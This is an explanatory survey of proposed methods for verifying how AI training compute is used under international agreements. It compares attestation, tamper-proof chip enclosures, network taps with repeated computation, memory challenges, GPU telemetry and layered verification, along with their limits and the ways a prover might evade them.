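Joint attestation depends on signatures from processors that the prover owns and Intel, AMD or NVIDIA designed. Some researchers would rather get the evidence from separate equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends that the field largely stop trying to build general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust.

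One reason not to rely on the host's own attestation is that a hardware backdoor can be very hard to detect. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which researchers built one into a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The circuit's layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Experience in nuclear arms control is also discouraging. Researchers there have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

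In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) take a middle position. They consider existing confidential computing very useful but expect new security features inside AI chips to take years. Separate devices might need only several months of focused work, because many of them do simple jobs and don't require the most advanced manufacturing.

These proposals all still require trust, but less in chip makers and more in inspectors, who have to confirm that the separate devices monitor everything they should.

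### Host processors from the verifier

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could repeat parts of the prover's work on its own small cluster, using CPUs and network chips from a supply chain it trusts. The AI chips in that cluster could remain untrusted.

The verifier could go further and supply the CPUs in the prover's own servers. The hypothetical data centre with 10,000 GPUs needs only 2,500 CPUs. If the verifier also controlled the host's software, it could see everything the host computes, including work on cores outside the attested guest. But the verifier's CPUs would handle the prover's unencrypted weights and training data, so the prover would have as much reason to distrust them as the verifier has to distrust the prover's Xeons.

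The two sides could try to vet one processor together. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Destructive checks on a random sample could miss an altered processor, and a single one might expose the data of a whole group of servers. Simpler chips are easier to inspect but would slow training. Both sides could supervise the manufacturing instead, though chip makers would resist revealing trade secrets.

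A more modest option is for the verifier to buy ordinary Xeons, install them under supervision and seal the servers. The prover would then have no chance to extract the processors' keys beforehand. The verifier would still depend on Intel and on the seals.

### Sealed enclosures around the AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes FlexHEG, a design that seals each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs claims about the AI chip. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. It has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

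The guarantee processor collects data from the AI chip and checks it against agreed rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it could simply sign a certificate that the owner can choose to show. The verifier would still have to trust this processor's design and manufacture, but it is smaller and has a narrower job than a Xeon or a B300.

When an enclosure holds only AI chips, the host stays outside. But any weights or gradients that the host exchanges with an AI chip have to cross the enclosure's boundary. If the guarantee processor recorded this traffic, a verifier could recalculate the updates of a sample of weights, as it could with the host's training log, but without any evidence from the CPU. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly at the start of training, Adam's update for a weight *w* with gradient *g* and running averages *m*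 and *v* is:

new m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new w = w − η × (new m) / (√(new v) + ε)

The prover declares the learning rate η and the constants β₁, β₂ and ε. Both averages start at zero. Anyone who knows a weight's starting value and all its gradients can therefore calculate every later value and compare it with what the host sends back.

The guarantee processors could secretly track 1,000 of the model's 70 billion weights. Over 100,000 training cycles, the gradients for those weights would take up 200 MB, compared with 14 million GB for all the weights. If the host altered a random 1% of the weights, the chance that none of the tracked weights were among them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

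This check is extrapolated from the published designs and has not been tested. It would have to allow for rounding and for training software that rescales all the gradients together. It also covers only the update. The guarantee processor would receive each batch but no information about where the host got it or about programs on the host that never use the AI chip.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that it would take one to two years to develop an enclosure that proves a chip's location, and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. An enclosure that also checks training would probably take longer.

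### Larger enclosures that include the host

Harack and colleagues point out that an enclosure can contain processors that nobody trusts, as long as trusted equipment controls what crosses its boundary. A larger enclosure can therefore include the host. They discuss three sizes above the single chip:

- A pod contains dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work on one job, such as a rack with 72 GPUs. A gateway computer could record everything that enters or leaves. An inspector might have to attend every repair.
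- A containerised data centre fits in a shipping container. The two sides inspect it together, and the prover can then move it to a secret location while it continues to report. This might suit armed forces, but a faulty part could mean bringing the container back for inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.
- A full data centre has inspected equipment and monitored connections to the outside world. It includes every host, but the verifier learns least about what happens inside.

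The boundary can also limit what a host contributes to work elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the data rate in and out of a group of chips (128, for example) so that the link can carry text but not gradients. A spare guest running the optimizer for GPUs in another building would have to receive 140 GB of gradients in every training cycle, which would take 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. The restriction suits servers that the prover has declared for inference, since large training runs need fast links.

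### Network taps and repeated computation

A network tap copies the data on a link without interrupting it. Cankaya's system uses taps as follows:

1. A tap on each group of servers hashes everything that enters or leaves. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the prover keeps the data.
2. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover the same signal that the verifier receives. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
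3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must enter the matching data into an isolated auditing environment inside the data centre.
4. At least three computers check the data and repeat the computation. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last, and they come from different supply chains.
5. The result leaves the building only if the computers agree. A disagreement leads to an investigation.

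Both sides must be able to inspect the splitters and the parts that force data to flow one way. These contain no digital logic, and the simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together.

Repeating the work takes a lot of computing power, which a small, secure computer may lack. Cankaya would let that computer delegate the arithmetic to an ordinary AI chip without revealing the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not simply return that answer.

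A tap outside the server can't capture the gradients that travel between its GPUs and CPUs. Repeating the computation partly makes up for this because it checks the server as a whole. If the host applied a different update, the weights from the repeated run would differ from the server's. Repeating 1% of the work in the hypothetical data centre would take the equivalent of 100 GPUs, or about 13 of the example servers.

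The rerun has to match the original closely. According to Cankaya, this requires knowing the hardware model, the exact weights, how the work was divided, the software versions and the batch sizes. The demonstration supporting this claim covers inference, not training. Reinforcement learning is harder still to check, because a model that generates its own data during training can't follow the verifiably random data order that Baker and colleagues would normally ask for. The verifier could use its own CPUs to rerun some of the tests that produce rewards, provided the prover had saved the files and settings each test started with.

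Taps also have practical limits. Baker and colleagues note that tapping every link between AI chips would mean modifying proprietary hardware that carries terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 GB per second, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so a tap there would have to sample the data or process it immediately. They also list as unsolved the problem of proving from such records that a cluster ran only the declared work. Cankaya avoids the fastest links by tapping the slower connection that brings in requests and files. For training, this means either drawing the perimeter around the whole cluster or adding taps that sample the fast links.

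### Undeclared work on the host

Repeating declared work doesn't reveal what else the CPUs did. Cankaya therefore proposes requiring the declared work to explain nearly all outgoing traffic. A prover could still compute something in secret, but would need a hidden channel to get the result out, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya considers keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them.

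At one kilobit per second, copying the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 35 years. But the same channel could carry 125 characters of text per second, which is enough for a prover to secretly use a model to answer questions.

Cankaya also describes memory challenges, which test the host's memory directly. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times each answer. A server can read its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. A prover that had moved the data elsewhere to free up space would therefore answer too slowly.

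The verifier could fill the 0.5 TB of host memory that the guest in the earlier example leaves unaccounted for, and let training continue in the rest. If the prover overwrote a tenth of the filled memory, 44 random requests would have a 99% chance of detecting it. The spare cores would then have little memory to work with, whatever Intel's attestation reported. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

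Other parts of the system are also unfinished. Cankaya wants a simple, hard-wired device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but nobody has built one. Cankaya's targets are deployment within weeks or months, at less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

### Verifiable confidential computing

Harack and colleagues describe an ideal in which nobody else can see the prover's computations, but the prover can later prove exactly and completely what it computed. They know of no system that achieves this, and they describe an approximation that uses two data centres. The prover's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, that fix the record of its work without revealing it. The prover later reveals the full record inside a neutral data centre, where software checks that the record matches the commitments and that the work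 followed the rules.

The commitments can come from confidential computing, in which case the evidence about the host is only as reliable as the host's attestation. They can also come from network equipment, which lets the verifier learn what the host sent and received regardless of what the CPU reports. The prover could use both, so that a stolen Intel key would not be enough to falsify the record.

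The method is hard to apply to AI systems that use the internet, because outside services could bring data in or carry it out. This matters for hosts that run software tools during reinforcement learning. A prover might also hide information in the last digits of ordinary numbers, where it would look like rounding noise. The neutral data centre also has to be built first. Harack and colleagues expect that serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years.

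### Measurements from GPUs and power meters

Training also leaves physical traces. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard GPU measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models. They also tested 20 families of techniques for disguising training. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on previously unseen disguises from outside attackers, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads.

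Rahman and Tajdari assume that, if the prover owns the machines, the hardware stops it from switching off the counters or changing their values. They write that Monfared and colleagues (2026) instead assume that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy, and look for timing and memory signals that remain usable in that case.

Neither method measures the CPU. Moving the optimizer to the host probably wouldn't hide training, because the GPUs would still compute gradients. The PCIe counters might also show the extra traffic. But GPU measurements can't identify the update rule, the source of the data or a second job on spare CPU cores.

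Baker and colleagues also propose power meters, which could cover a whole server. CPUs use much less power than the eight GPUs beside them, so a few seconds of extra CPU work could easily fall within the margin of error.

### The options compared

| Option | Coverage of the host | Trust in the chip maker | Physical access required | Disclosure of secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attestation | Attested guests; the rest only with a measured hypervisor | High: Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Seals and inspections | Low, but someone must review the code | On sale |
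| CPUs from the verifier | Everything, if the verifier also controls the host software | Moves to a maker the verifier trusts | Installation and seals | High: the CPUs handle weights and data | Possible for a small cluster |
| FlexHEG around AI chips | Data exchanged with the AI chips | Moves to the maker of the guarantee processor | Fitting an enclosure to every chip or group | Low if the checks stay inside | Proposed design |
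| Taps and a trusted cluster (Baker and colleagues) | Results of declared work | Low for the prover's chips | Taps, inspections and a shared cluster | Samples enter the cluster | Main analysis unsolved |
| Cankaya's system | Results of declared work, perhaps memory use | Low: each side trusts its own devices | Constant monitoring | Hashes leave; samples stay in the building | Draft, with untested parts |
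| Verifiable confidential computing (Harack and colleagues) | Attested software, network traffic or both | High with attestation, lower with network equipment | Inspection and monitoring of both data centres | Records enter a neutral data centre | Perhaps a few years |
| GPU measurements | None directly | High: relies on the GPU's counters | None for remote readings | Very low | Classifier works; counters need protection |

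No option covers the whole host, discloses little, and uses only equipment that is already on sale. Joint attestation can identify the host's software today, but a prover can forge the reports. Repeating the computation makes it harder for the prover to falsify declared results, and reveals less about everything else.

### Combining layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These layers can support one another. For example, a prover who attacks host memory needs people to open servers, attach equipment and run the undeclared job, and any of those people might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but automation could reduce the number of people who know about a future project.

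Adding layers helps much less if one weakness defeats them all. Suppose each layer has a 20% chance of missing a violation. Two independent layers would both miss it 4% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the prover has found a way around every layer at once:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20² = 0.136

The chance of a miss rises to 13.6%. A third layer with the same shared weakness would lower it only to 10.7%.

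These proposals have shared weaknesses. Almost all depend on seals, cameras or inspectors, and they check only the machines that the verifier knows about. In the Oxford design, both kinds of commitment lead to the same neutral data centre, which itself uses confidential computing. Cankaya warns that cross-checking between computers works only if the machines don't share vulnerabilities, and recommends using separate suppliers and as little common code as possible.

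Layers can also interfere with each other, as when confidential computing encrypts the traffic that a tap needs to read. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the prover oversees, or running most training without confidential computing and testing it occasionally on a small share of the hardware. The second option would keep traffic readable, but the verifier would lose continuous joint attestation.

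More layers also produce more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If all 10,000 GPUs in the data centre were running permitted inference, a single check would wrongly flag about 300. Cankaya notes that a failed hash could come from cheating, faulty software or a random memory error, and that a prover could use this uncertainty as an excuse. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed and how much more the prover must disclose at each stage.
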